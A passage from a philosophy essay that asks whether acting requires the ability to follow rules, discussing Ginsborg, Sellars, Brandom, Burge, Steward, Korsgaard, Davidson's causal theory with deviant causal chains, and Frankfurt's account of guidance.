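Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot that has learnt to say "green" when its trainer shows it something green. Suppose that everything in its training was also opaque and inedible. The parrot will still say "green" to a translucent green cup or a green apple. Its training doesn't explain this, since it was equally consistent with saying "green" only to green things that are opaque and inedible. The parrot is built to generalise from such training in this way. Ginsborg thinks the same is true of the child who says 42, and that the causes of her behaviour could be just like the parrot's. But unlike the parrot, the child also takes what she says to fit.

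Ginsborg can therefore answer the sceptic that Ruth meant addition because she was disposed to give sums and to take each one, as she gave it, to be appropriate in light of her earlier answers. If she forgets to carry and says 115, she has failed to do what she is disposed to regard as appropriate, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make her answer a mistake.

Regarding one's answer as appropriate is probably not enough to follow a rule. When Ruth forgets to carry and says 115 instead of 125, she presumably regards 115 as appropriate when she says it. To count this as a mistake, we have to treat her disposition to approve of 125 as the one that matters and her disposition to approve of 115 as interference, which raises the problem about errors again. Ginsborg assumes, for the purposes of the paper, that the problems about errors and finitude have solutions. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and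 Primitive Normativity* (2019), a critique of her view published in *Mind*, argues that her response to the finitude problem is inadequate.

Other people may also find different continuations appropriate. Ginsborg imagines a child who is just as sure of 43 as the first child is of 42. She denies that the two are on a par, because it is more intuitive that 42 is appropriate, and she doesn't think a conflicting intuition undermines this one. She says the same about a child who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The full sequence lists the neighbours of the Mersenne primes (3, 7, 31, 127 and so on, the primes that are one less than a power of two). Ginsborg thinks that this child, though a prodigy, owes us an explanation, whereas a child who says 10 does not. This seems right about what we would demand of the two children, but someone already worried by quus will want to know why our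 finding 10 natural makes it appropriate.

The sceptic could also ask what the child means by "appropriate". Ginsborg replies that this is a special case, because the child's grasp of the idea does not depend on how she has used the word before. Ginsborg admits that her account leaves one normative attitude unexplained. *Meaning, Justification, and 'Primitive Normativity'* (Haddock 2011) critically examines whether Ginsborg escapes Kripke's regress. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* (Thornton 2021) argues that the child has a local conception of what she is doing, rather than none.

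The most important difficulty here concerns guidance. *Rule-Following I* (Reiland 2024) describes following a rule as a matter of seeming both guided and normatively constrained by something general. Ginsborg's child has a sense of being constrained, but on Ginsborg's own account that sense does not explain why the child says 42. The child takes 42 to be appropriate because she is naturally inclined to say it. The critique in *Mind* also objects to this, holding that a speaker's understanding of a word guides her use of it. If following a rule requires guidance, Ginsborg has explained how the child's answers could count as mistakes, but not how the child follows a rule.

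### Sellars on behaviour that exists because of a pattern

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had faced a similar regress in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). If learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its words, a learner has to understand those rules to obey them, and she seems to need a language in which to state them before she can understand them. She would have to learn that language first, by obeying its rules, and so could never begin.

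Sellars avoids the regress by identifying pattern-governed behaviour, which lies between obeying a rule and merely happening to fit one. One of his examples is the dance of a honeybee that has found food. The bee does not intend to perform the dance and has no idea of its pattern. But each wiggle occurs because of the pattern, since natural selection favoured bees whose movements made it up. In a later definition, from a 1974 paper quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars explains pattern-governed behaviour by selective reinforcement. A tendency to behave in line with the pattern has been strengthened, and tendencies to depart from it have died out.

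With children, other people do the reinforcing. Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, and this rule gives the clock's owner, not the clock, something to do. Similarly, it ought to be the case that a child says "red" when she sees something red and asks herself its colour. Her parents understand this rule and act on it by encouraging and correcting her. She can come to satisfy it without understanding it, and later she learns enough to train others.

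Sellars does not regard pattern-governed behaviour as action. When a trained speaker responds to a tomato with "That's red", or moves from "It's raining" to "The streets will be wet", she is not deciding to do something in order to comply with a rule. Sellars therefore thinks that much of what people say and think depends on rules but is not done on purpose. If he is right, dependence on rules is not enough to make behaviour an action.

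It is less clear that reinforcement can pick out one pattern. Ginsborg's parrot was rewarded for saying "green" to things that were green, opaque and inedible, so the rewards fitted several patterns. Sellars can answer that the parents have a particular pattern in mind. But then the child's behaviour has a definite pattern only because the parents grasp a definite rule, and we can ask Kripke's question about the parents. Gauker (2025) makes the related complaint that Sellars explains meaning through rule-governed moves and transitions but does not clearly explain what these are.

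### Brandom on keeping score

Robert Brandom, who builds on Sellars, begins *Making It Explicit* (1994) by rejecting two views of norms. One is that all norms are explicit rules, which leads to Wittgenstein's regress. The other is that norms are regularities, so that making a mistake means breaking one. Brandom objects that any stretch of behaviour fits too many regularities. If Ruth answers 5, she breaks the regularity of giving sums but keeps the regularity of giving quums. Any answer she gives will fit some regularity, so we cannot tell which answers are mistakes until we know which regularity she ought to keep.

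Enforcement by other people doesn't settle which regularity is the right one. Brandom considers a community that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. The beatings are also behaviour, so they too fit many regularities, and people can beat someone who did nothing wrong. He thinks the beating has to be the correct response, and whether it is correct is another question about norms. Brandom accepts that his explanation of norms always relies on further norms. In his view, norms are implicit in what people do when they treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, and treating someone in this way can itself be correct or incorrect.

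His account of language explains this in terms of commitments and entitlements, which *Making 'Reasons' Explicit* identifies as his two primitive normative concepts. Suppose Anna tells Ben that her fence is green all over. Ben keeps a kind of score, now treating her as committed to the fence being coloured and as not entitled to say that it is red. He may ask what entitles her to say that it is green, and she may answer that she painted it. If she then says that it has no colour at all, he can hold her to her earlier claim. Anna keeps score on Ben in the same way, and each also keeps score on themselves.

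Brandom uses this to explain how everyone could be wrong. Ben distinguishes what Anna thinks she is committed to from what he thinks she is really committed to. If she has bought 68 tiles and then another 57, he will treat her as committed to having 125, even if she insists she has 115. He can draw the same distinction for any number of people, including everyone who trusted Shanks's digits, so the community as a whole has no special authority. But Ben's score is only his own view, and Anna may think he is wrong. Brandom would say we can only settle their disagreement by keeping score ourselves.

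This won't satisfy the sceptic, who asked for a fact that makes one score right. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the opening chapter of the book one of its most unsatisfactory sections, and says that Brandom tries to use the concept of a social norm as a primitive. Like Ginsborg, Brandom ends his explanation with something normative that he does not reduce to anything else, but his is a practice that needs at least two people, while hers is an attitude that one child could have.

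### A ladder of conditions

These philosophers disagree partly because they have different achievements in mind. We can order the conditions they discuss from least to most demanding, using the sorting of green things as an example.

1. **Regularity.** Something responds to green things in one way and to everything else in another.
2. **Shaping by correction.** It responds like this because others rewarded responses that fitted the pattern and discouraged those that did not, as with the parrot.
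3. **Sensitivity to one's own mistakes.** A child drops a blue spoon into the box of green things, frowns, and takes it out again without anyone telling her to.
4. **Grasp of the rule as a reason.** An adult puts the green spoon in the box because the instructions require it, and would put it elsewhere if they required that.

Nobody discussed here thinks that regular behaviour alone is enough. The dispositional theory comes closest, since on that theory regularity in good conditions is enough. Sellars thinks pattern-governed behaviour must be shaped by correction (or by natural selection, in the bee's case), but he reserves obeying a rule for those who grasp the rule, as the child's parents do. Wittgenstein also requires training, along with an established custom. On Kripke's solution, a speaker must agree with her community well enough to pass its checks. This is a condition on how others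 may describe her, not on what goes on inside her.

Ginsborg requires more than correction but slightly less than sensitivity to mistakes. In her example, a child must take 42 to be the appropriate thing to say, but need not think that another child who says 43 has made a mistake. For all the first child knows, the other is just saying numbers. Winch requires a rule-follower to be able to see that one way of going on is right and another wrong. Brandom requires a rule-follower to assess what she and others do and to answer for her commitments. He also requires her to give reasons, which comes close to requiring that she grasp a rule as a reason.

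According to Ginsborg, Boghossian holds that following a rule in the ordinary sense involves intentionally trying to do what it requires. This fits the adult with the instructions well, but *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* identifies two problems for such a view before defending it. The first, from Kripke, is that the rule seems to require more than anyone's intention could contain. The second, from Boghossian himself, is a regress. Suppose a driver intends to follow the rule "if the light is red, stop". She sees that the light is red and has to infer that she should stop. If inferring is also following a rule, and following a rule always takes an intention of this sort, she needs a further intention and a further inference before she can brake.

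Stout, in *Being subject to the rule to do what the rules tell you*, tries to describe responsiveness to rules without adding an extra mental step. Iron rusts in damp air, so it responds to moisture, but it does not respond to the rule that iron rusts in damp air. If scientists printed the opposite rule in their textbooks, the iron would still rust. A rational agent's behaviour, by contrast, changes when the rules do. Stout describes such an agent as subject to the second-order rule that whatever the first-order rules require should happen. This rule describes how the agent works, and the agent does not have to consult it, just as iron rusts without consulting the laws of chemistry.

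Stout presents this as an improvement on Brandom, who has the agent first acknowledge a rule and then respond to her acknowledgement. Stout objects that this places all the rationality in forming an attitude and makes the action a mere effect. His own account avoids that problem, and it stops the regress because no interpretation comes between the rule and the act. But he assumes that the rules require one thing of her rather than another. A believer in quus would ask what the rule for "plus" requires Ruth to do with 68 and 57, and Stout's account provides no answer.

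The claim that acting requires the ability to follow rules is much stronger if following a rule means grasping it as a reason than if it means behaving in a way that correction has shaped. The parrot meets the weaker condition. Ginsborg's child doesn't meet the stronger one, at least while she is learning to count by twos, yet she certainly seems to be doing something when she says 42. Stout writes that sensitivity to rules is essential for intentional agency, but he calls this a presumption he shares with Brandom and doesn't argue for it further.

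## Do animals, infants and people acting from habit act without rules?

According to the claim about agents, only a being able to follow rules can act. Babies and many animals look like counterexamples, because they seem to act without being able to follow rules. An adult acting from habit is not a counterexample, because she can follow rules even if she isn't following one now. Philosophers often discuss habits alongside animals, but habits can at most refute the claim about every action.

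Which animals are counterexamples depends on which conditions for following a rule we adopt. If being shaped by correction is enough, Winch's trained dog is not a counterexample, though an untrained spider may still be one. If we adopt the more demanding conditions, the dog may be one too.

### Burge's primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) that very simple creatures act. According to Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019), Burge starts from examples of activity such as swimming, eating, mating and navigating. He regards swimming as active whether the swimmer is a person, a fish or a paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. He thinks that in all these examples the whole organism behaves in a functioning, coordinated way, and that the behaviour comes from its central capacities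 and not purely from a subsystem.

When a paramecium eats, it turns its body so that the opening of its gullet faces the food. The whole animal does this, whereas only part of it is involved when proteins pass through its membrane. Burge also excludes from action some things that whole animals do, such as shivering, coughing, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights. Shivering keeps the body warm, but he considers it a peripheral, reflexive process.

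Burge's natural norms explain how a creature can fail without breaking a rule it has grasped. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, quotes Burge's view that such norms apply whether or not any individual sets or accepts them. A paramecium that turned its gullet away from the food would be eating badly without having misunderstood anything. If this is right, Winch was mistaken to infer a rule from the possibility of going wrong.

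Pollon objects that Burge cannot separate actions from other behaviour. Burge roughly equates the central processes in larger animals with those that the central nervous system controls. But the hypothalamus controls shivering and the brain stem controls coughing, so both would count as actions. Even the knee jerk depends on the spinal cord, which is part of the central nervous system. In a single cell, the nearest equivalent is the nucleus, which helps regulate nearly everything the cell does. Burge might reply that he offered a rough guide to his examples, not a definition. Pollon answers that an account is trivial if it keeps its examples whatever biologists discover, because no evidence could count against it.

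This objection is serious if we want Burge's account to settle doubtful cases such as the paramecium. But it doesn't help the defender of rules. Burge has failed to explain how swimming differs from shivering, but it isn't plausible that they differ because swimmers follow a rule.

Pollon's own account of action doesn't require rules either. He holds that a creature acts when it moves towards the best overall place for its competing needs. One of his examples is *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean that uses several senses to migrate up and down through the water each day. Biologists can test this account, but it doesn't seem to cover a driver who raises an arm while staying in his seat.

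### Steward's cockerel

The British philosopher Helen Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, expects more of an agent than Burge does. She begins with Wittgenstein's remark that we say the cock calls the hens by crowing, but that this would look quite different if we imagined the crowing set the hens in motion by some kind of physical causation. Steward asks what we would then have stopped believing about the cock. She thinks we probably never credited him with a belief as elaborate as that his crowing would encourage the hens to approach, but we did think he was doing something with his body.

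Steward lists four marks of an agent: it can move at least some parts of its body; it is a centre of some form of subjectivity; it has at least simple mental states, such as perceiving, wanting and trying; and it settles certain matters about how its body moves. Instinct may make a cockerel look for shade, but the bird settles where to look and which way to go, and nothing has fixed every detail beforehand. Steward sees nothing in these marks that rules out an artificial agent, though she suspects agency will turn out to be biological.

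Steward's third mark bears most directly on rules. Donald Davidson denied that a creature without language could act intentionally, because he thought such a creature could not have beliefs. Steward replies that if the cockerel suddenly crosses the yard, we explain this by saying that he saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to get nearer to the hens. None of these verbs needs a "that" clause, so none obviously attributes a belief. If seeing, wanting and trying in this way are enough for action, acting does not require concepts, and the first premise of the argument for rules that Pettit drew from Winch is not true of all agents.

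However, the grammar of "want" is rather weak evidence about what goes on in a cockerel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Kim Sterelny's point that we can sometimes explain behaviour equally well by drives, which need not represent anything, as by desires. If drives can explain everything the cockerel does, Steward's critics may say that the cockerel wants nothing. They would still have to show that a creature with only drives settles nothing about its movements.

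Steward also appeals to research on how infants recognise agents. Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large one. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them. Steward concludes that we grasp the idea of pursuing a goal before we understand belief. But the circles were not pursuing anything, so although the experiment shows how readily we see agency, it doesn't show which things have it. Steward more or less accepts this, writing that she is less concerned to show that animals are agents than to insist that we find it almost impossible not to see them as agents.

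Steward does exclude some animals. She thinks a few simple equations describe how a paramecium moves through water, so there is nothing left for the paramecium to settle. Burge counts the paramecium as an agent, but he and Steward disagree about control, not rules. Steward's account of control also requires that nothing necessitate the movements an agent settles, so on her view, if determinism is true, neither cockerels nor people act. We can drop this requirement and still think that the cockerel controls where he goes.

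### Babies reaching

Infants also do things themselves from a very early age. Audrey van der Meer and colleagues (1995) attached small weights to the wrists of babies a few weeks old to pull their arms down. The babies held an arm up against the pull when they could see it, directly or on a video screen, and let it sink when they could not. A reflex against the pull would have raised the arm in both cases. Claes von Hofsten (1980) found that babies of about eighteen weeks can reach for a moving object by aiming at where it will be.

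A baby who reaches for a ring and misses has failed to get what she wanted. But nobody has taught her the right way to reach, and any other way of getting the ring would have worked as well. Like the walk in MacIntyre's example, her reach can go wrong only by failing to achieve her goal.

Someone might defend the claim that agents must be able to follow rules by saying that babies are able to, in the sense that they will normally grow up to do so. This wouldn't help with spiders. Suppose also that two babies reach for the same ring in the same way, but one has an illness that will prevent her from ever learning a rule. The defense would imply that only the other baby acted, which would be strange.

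A defender could instead deny that any baby acts, but there is an obvious difference between a baby who holds her arm up against a weight and one whose arm a nurse lifts. This looks like the difference between raising an arm and the arm merely rising, which a theory of action should not have to ignore.

### Experts and habits

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), mentions absent-minded people who go to their bedrooms to dress for dinner and end up undressed and in bed. Taking off a shirt is something such a person does, even if he isn't thinking about it. It is a mistake only because he meant to dress for dinner, and the same movements would have been fine if he had gone upstairs to sleep.

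The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also thought that people stop following rules once they become skilled. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe how a learner driver changes gear at the speeds an instructor has given, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without applying any rule. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the expert must be applying the old rules unconsciously. He compared this idea to supposing that someone who learnt to cycle with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

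The brothers also report an experiment with the chess master Julio Kaplan. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own. The experiment tested only one player, but it suggests that he could play well without much conscious calculation.

Like Wittgenstein's ordinary pupil, Kaplan could follow a rule without consulting it, and he presumably still moved his bishops diagonally while he was adding. He may have stopped relying on advice about playing well, such as "control the centre". So Dreyfus's claim is plausible for the rules of thumb that teachers give beginners, but his examples don't show that experts stop following constitutive rules.

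In *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011) reject Dreyfus's further claim that "mindedness is the enemy of embodied coping". Their main example is a top cricketer who has less than half a second to hit a ball travelling at 140 km/h. His stroke is as fast as a reflex, yet he draws on his experience of this bowler and these conditions, and on his awareness of the state of the match, to hit the ball through a gap in the field. They also describe a skier who notices the snow freezing as the sun leaves the slope and adjusts her turns. They think that even when we brush our teeth, we can remain open to whatever is unusual about today.

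These examples are strong evidence against the idea that skilled movement is mindless, but they don't show that it requires following rules. Sutton and colleagues themselves deny that the thinking consists of deliberation or of instructions to the body. A batsman who aims left because a fielder has moved right has a reason for doing so, but he need not have a rule about fielders.

### Is there one rule that every agent follows?

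Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on him. Philosophers call this the instrumental principle. It might supply the rule that seems to be missing from the baby's reach and the cockerel's walk, since both have ends. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has done the most to connect the principle with action, in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) and *Self-Constitution* (2009). One of her examples is Howard, who is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections.

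We can use Howard to set out a Kantian argument for the claim about agents.

1. To act is to pursue an end, which is more than to wish for something. Howard may wish to live past fifty and do nothing about it, but if he makes it his end, he sets himself to bring it about.
2. To set oneself to bring something about is to commit oneself to taking the necessary means.
3. It must be possible to fail to keep this commitment. If Howard's end simply changed whenever a needle frightened him, nothing he did could ever count as failing to pursue it.
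4. The commitment must therefore be general, in that it holds even when the agent would rather do something else.
5. A creature without any such commitment would do whatever its strongest impulse made it do. Its impulses would move it about, and it would not itself be doing anything.
6. So anything that acts answers to at least one principle, which is to take the necessary means to its ends.

The first four steps are plausible for Howard. The principle explains what is wrong with keeping his end while refusing the only means to it. It doesn't require him to have the injections, since he could give up the end instead.

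The fifth step overlooks the possibility that an animal's behaviour can have the kind of unity Korsgaard looks for without the animal having made a commitment. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, points out that an animal can try, err and try again, using different means to the same end. When a cat finds the door shut and goes round to the window, its movements change but its end stays the same, so it is not controlled by each new impulse. Hurley argues that animals can have reasons of their own which they have not conceptualised. Steward suspects that Kantians miss such possibilities because they have paid more attention to a rich form of rationality than to control of the body.

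Even if we accept the sixth step, it doesn't follow that everything that acts can follow a rule. A fluttering heart falls short of a standard for hearts, but hearts don't follow rules. Howard is different because he can see that his refusal conflicts with his end, and seeing this can lead him to change his mind. The cat may notice that the door is shut, but we have no reason to think it notices that it ought to take the means to its ends.

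Agents also couldn't always apply the principle before taking a means to an end. Applying it would itself be a means to that end, so they would have to apply it again first, and so on, in the same regress that Achilles faces with the Tortoise. Korsgaard can reply that the principle describes what it is to pursue an end and is not a premise for the agent to consult. But then a creature could fit the principle just by pursuing ends, which gives us no reason to think that it follows a rule.

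### Korsgaard's own view of animals

Korsgaard holds that animals can act. In *Self-Constitution* she argues that an animal's instincts serve as its principles. They shape what it perceives as food or danger and how it responds, and because they belong to its own nature, the movements they produce are its own. In "Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action" (2006) she describes a scale that runs from a spider crawling towards a moth in its web to a tiger standing downwind of its prey. Korsgaard thinks the tiger may even have a purpose in mind, but that it can't ask itself whether to pursue that purpose.

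This largely concedes the critics' point. A spider cannot consider its instincts or decide to override them, and if it goes the wrong way, it may have no idea that it has made a mistake. If instincts count as principles, then a creature can act on a principle even if it can follow rules only in the weakest sense.

Korsgaard can still say that an agent's movements must come from something general in its own nature, not from whatever happens to push it. But this condition isn't enough for action, because the knee jerk also comes from something general in how our bodies work. She would exclude the knee jerk because the patient's perception doesn't guide it. That seems right, but it suggests that the spider's crawl is an action because perception guides it, and that calling its instincts principles adds little.

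### Rational agents

Korsgaard's argument is much better as an argument about self-conscious agents. Howard is aware that he is inclined to refuse the injections and that fear is what inclines him. He can therefore ask whether the fear is a good reason to refuse. His inclination can't answer this, because it is what he is asking about, so he seems to need some more general standard. The narrower claim is that a being which can question its inclinations, and act on the answer, must be able to follow rules. (If we define rational agents as beings that grasp rules as reasons, it is true that they can follow rules, but only by definition.)

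Not everyone accepts even this narrower claim. Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that we can recognise a reason in a particular case without relying on a principle that covers other cases. A woman may stop her car because a cyclist is bleeding, without thinking that bleeding is always a reason to stop. Korsgaard's defenders can answer that the woman must at least have the concept of bleeding, and that having a concept involves following a rule. That claim about concepts was the second premise of Pettit's argument, and animals and babies don't refute it if they act without concepts. The narrower claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on a disputed theory of concepts.

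How much of human life the narrower claim covers depends partly on how rationality relates to our other capacities. Ward (2025) favours the view that rationality changes all of them, as chocolate baked into a cupcake changes the whole cake, rather than being an extra capacity on top. If he is right, an adult's reach for a cup may differ in kind from a baby's, even when the adult isn't thinking about it. But it wouldn't follow that the baby does nothing.

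*Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* argues that exercising higher rational capacities in action requires a more basic power to initiate and control one's own movements. If so, Howard can act on a principle only because he can already move himself, and the claim about agents reverses this dependence. A being that cannot follow rules would then not be an agent of Howard's kind, but it might still act in the way a baby or a cockerel does.

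## Can causes, purposes or control mark off action instead?

If a baby who cannot follow rules acts when she reaches for a ring, something other than rule-following must make the movement an action. According to the most popular suggestion, the causal theory of action, a movement is an action because the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions caused it in the right way. The idea is very old, but when Davidson defended it in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Melden, Winch and others influenced by Wittgenstein were arguing that reasons could not be causes. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) includes the paper and later ones in which he revised his view.

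### Davidson's three conditions

Davidson holds that a person does something for a reason only if:

1. she has a favourable attitude towards doing things of a certain kind,
2. she believes that what she is doing is of that kind, and
3. this attitude and this belief cause her to do it.

The woman at the light switch wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. This desire and belief together cause her to flip it. She has no such desire or belief about alerting the burglar.

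Davidson's "pro attitudes" include desires, moral convictions and passing urges. The agent need not think the action worth doing, even while doing it. Davidson's example is a man who gives in to a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, though he doesn't think it worth doing. The attitude must be towards a kind of action, not a particular one. The woman could satisfy her desire to turn on the light by using either hand. Hunter (2015) explains in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that this is because a desire about one particular event could not exist before the event did, so it could not have caused it.

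### Which reason did she act on?

Melden explained why the driver's raised arm is a signal by describing the practice around it. Davidson agrees that we often explain an action by placing it in a wider pattern, but thinks this leaves something out. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that drivers signal by raising an arm, and he then raises his arm. He might still only be pointing out a buzzard to his daughter. In that case he had a reason to signal, but it isn't why he raised his arm. More detail about the rules of the road won't help, because the same rules apply to a driver who signals and to one who points. On Davidson's view, the difference is that the desire to signal causes one driver's arm to go up but not the other's.

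Davidson also describes someone who is poisoning Charles. She wants to save him pain, but she also wants him out of the way. Either reason would make sense of what she is doing, and she may sincerely but wrongly believe that she is acting out of mercy. So there seems to be a fact about which reason she acted on that neither the wider pattern nor her own testimony settles.

Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main argument for treating this "because" as causal is that there is no real alternative. Some philosophers disagree, holding that we explain actions by their purposes and that such explanations are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, she ate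 it for her health.

This test can give the wrong answer. Suppose Mary is eating the asparagus purely for its taste. If it had been unhealthy, guilt would have stopped her, and if it had tasted bad, she would have remembered her health and eaten it anyway. She then wrongly passes the test for eating it for her health. Defenders of purposes can reply that her purpose was pleasure, but they must then explain what makes it her purpose, which was Davidson's question.

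Davidson also answers objections to the idea that reasons are causes. Melden had challenged causal theorists to find an event that occurs in all and only the cases where someone intentionally raises an arm. Davidson admits that there isn't one, but points out that bridge failures have no common and unique cause either. In the driver's case, the event may just be noticing that his turn is coming up. Melden also worried that someone whose desires caused his movements would be their helpless victim. Davidson sees no reason to accept this, since the causes are the person's own attitudes and not another agent.

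The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré objected instead that causes seem to imply general laws, but a man who gives in to a threat today might resist the same threat tomorrow. Davidson replies that we can know that one event caused another without knowing a law about events of those kinds. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody expects a law relating what appears on those pages. A law may still apply to the two events when we describe them in the terms of physics.

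Sandis (2015) complains in *One Fell Swoop* that Davidson grouped together philosophers who disagreed with one another and so lost some of their distinctions. He may well be right, but Melden still has to explain the difference between the driver who signals and the driver who points.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson's three conditions are necessary for acting for a reason, but he later gave an example to show that they are not sufficient. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls.

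The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his hold would achieve this, and this desire and belief cause his hold to loosen. But he did not let go intentionally. His hands slipped, and the slipping was no more his action than a knee jerk. We can't solve the problem by adding that his desire and belief must first cause him to want to loosen his hold, because this further want might be what unnerves him. Requiring an intention doesn't help either, because he might form the intention to let go in a minute's time and be so horrified at himself that he loses his grip now.

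Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The obvious response is that the attitudes must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is, but others have been more hopeful.

One proposal is that events must go according to the agent's plan. It was meant for a different sort of case, in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, who trample the enemy to death. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that the killing was not intentional because the man expected the bullet to kill his enemy. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that we can always find a deviation that the plan fails to exclude. For example, the bullet might hit the victim's chest, as planned, but he is wearing a bulletproof vest and dies because he falls on a knife. A plan that excluded every such case would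 have to be more detailed than any that people actually have.

I don't find this entirely convincing, because "the bullet will wound him fatally" is a simple plan that excludes both the pigs and the knife.

 

Di Nucci gives a better example, in which Ian plans to shoot Jen through the forehead. The bullet goes exactly where he meant it to, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it there. Everything goes according to Ian's plan, yet the superhero, rather than Ian, seems to kill Jen. Appealing to plans helps even less with the climber. He had thought only of loosening his hold, and his hold did loosen, so nothing went against his plan.

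Another proposal is that an intention must be the immediate cause of the movement. This rules out the climber's case as an action, because his nerves come between his thought and the loosening of his hands. But signals in the brain and spinal cord also come between intention and movement in ordinary action. We would have to explain why a movement caused through these signals can still be an action when one caused through an attack of nerves is not.

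Markus Schlosser's explanation is that the attitudes must cause the movement in virtue of their content, meaning what the agent wants and believes. He argues that nervousness has no content, so the climber's hands do not respond to what the climber was thinking. Di Nucci replies that Schlosser merely stipulates this. The reply seems fair, since the climber is nervous because he was thinking of dropping a man, and his hands would have been steady if he had been thinking about something harmless.

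The most promising repair requires that the movement adjust to what the agent is trying to do. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who meant to let go would have opened his hands wider. If he had noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, he would not have bothered to let go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the unnerved climber's hands would not have adjusted in either case. Speaks describes a combined view in which simple bodily actions require the agent's continued guidance, and their further results must come about according to a plan.

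This explains what is wrong in the climber's case, but sensitivity is probably not enough. Suppose Di Nucci's superhero can read Ian's mind and would have steered the bullet wherever Ian wanted. The bullet's path is then sensitive to Ian's aims, but the superhero still seems to be the one who kills Jen, or at least to share in killing her. If a guidance chip in the bullet had steered it the same way, we would say without hesitation that Ian killed her. So it matters what makes the movement sensitive, and causal theorists have not agreed on how to specify that without presupposing that the agent is in control.

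Di Nucci concludes that we should give up the causal theory and explain action by control. But the climber example refutes only the view that a movement's earlier history alone makes it an action. Causal theorists can say that a desire must keep guiding the movement after starting it, and Di Nucci allows that causal mechanisms may make up an agent's control. The two sides still disagree about whether those mechanisms must include attitudes with the right content.

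On the repaired causal theory, a system acts only if it has states that play the roles of wanting a result and believing its behaviour will bring it about, and these states both produce the behaviour and keep adjusting it. The theory doesn't mention rules. But if having beliefs requires concepts, and having concepts requires following rules, as Pettit argues on Winch's behalf, then only beings that can follow rules will meet these conditions.

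### Frankfurt's guidance

Harry Frankfurt rejects the causal theory in *The problem of action* (1988), an essay first published in 1978. He accepts that actions have causes but denies that having any particular kind of causal history is part of what makes them actions. He thinks that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent is guiding it while it happens.

Frankfurt starts from purposive behaviour. As Di Nucci quotes him, behaviour is purposive when adjustments would compensate for forces that interfere with it, and when whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. Suppose a gust of wind blows a walker off the path and he steps back onto it. The gust explains why he left the path but not why he returned. If the wind had also blown him back, his return would not have been purposive.

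The adjustments don't have to take place. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he does nothing. The car's movement is still under his guidance, because he is ready to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively. This also keeps the account from being circular. If guiding a movement were always a further action, the account would explain action by appealing to another action.

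Not all purposive behaviour is action, however. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but the person doesn't guide it. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes movements that the agent guides from movements guided by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent.

Frankfurt uses a spider to argue that this distinction doesn't depend on distinctively human abilities. A spider walking across a table differs from a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings, and Frankfurt thinks this is the same as the difference between a person's raising an arm and the arm's merely rising. If so, we can't explain the difference in people by anything that spiders lack. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* quotes his conclusion that the explanation cannot rely on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders". This would exclude explanations that appeal to following rules, weighing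 up reasons or forming plans.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders don't have intentions. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by detours on which they lose sight of it, which looks a lot like having an aim. If spiders do have intentions, the argument no longer counts against the causal theory. It would still count against the practice account, since a spider could intend to catch a fly without being able to follow a rule.

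A defender of rules could also argue that the two contrasts differ because human action differs in kind from what spiders do. But that difference would not show that the spider does nothing, just as Ward's view of rationality did not show that a baby does nothing.

Guidance also has problems. A darts player has no time to correct the last flick of her wrist once it has begun. Frankfurt could answer that she guides the throw as a whole, and that guidance need only be more or less effective. It is harder to explain what makes a mechanism's adjustments count as guidance by the agent. A mechanism in the spider adjusts its legs, and a mechanism in a person adjusts the pupils. We want to say that the spider guides its legs and that the person doesn't guide her pupils, but we can't explain the difference using Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour. Burge faced much the same difficulty in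 distinguishing swimming from shivering.

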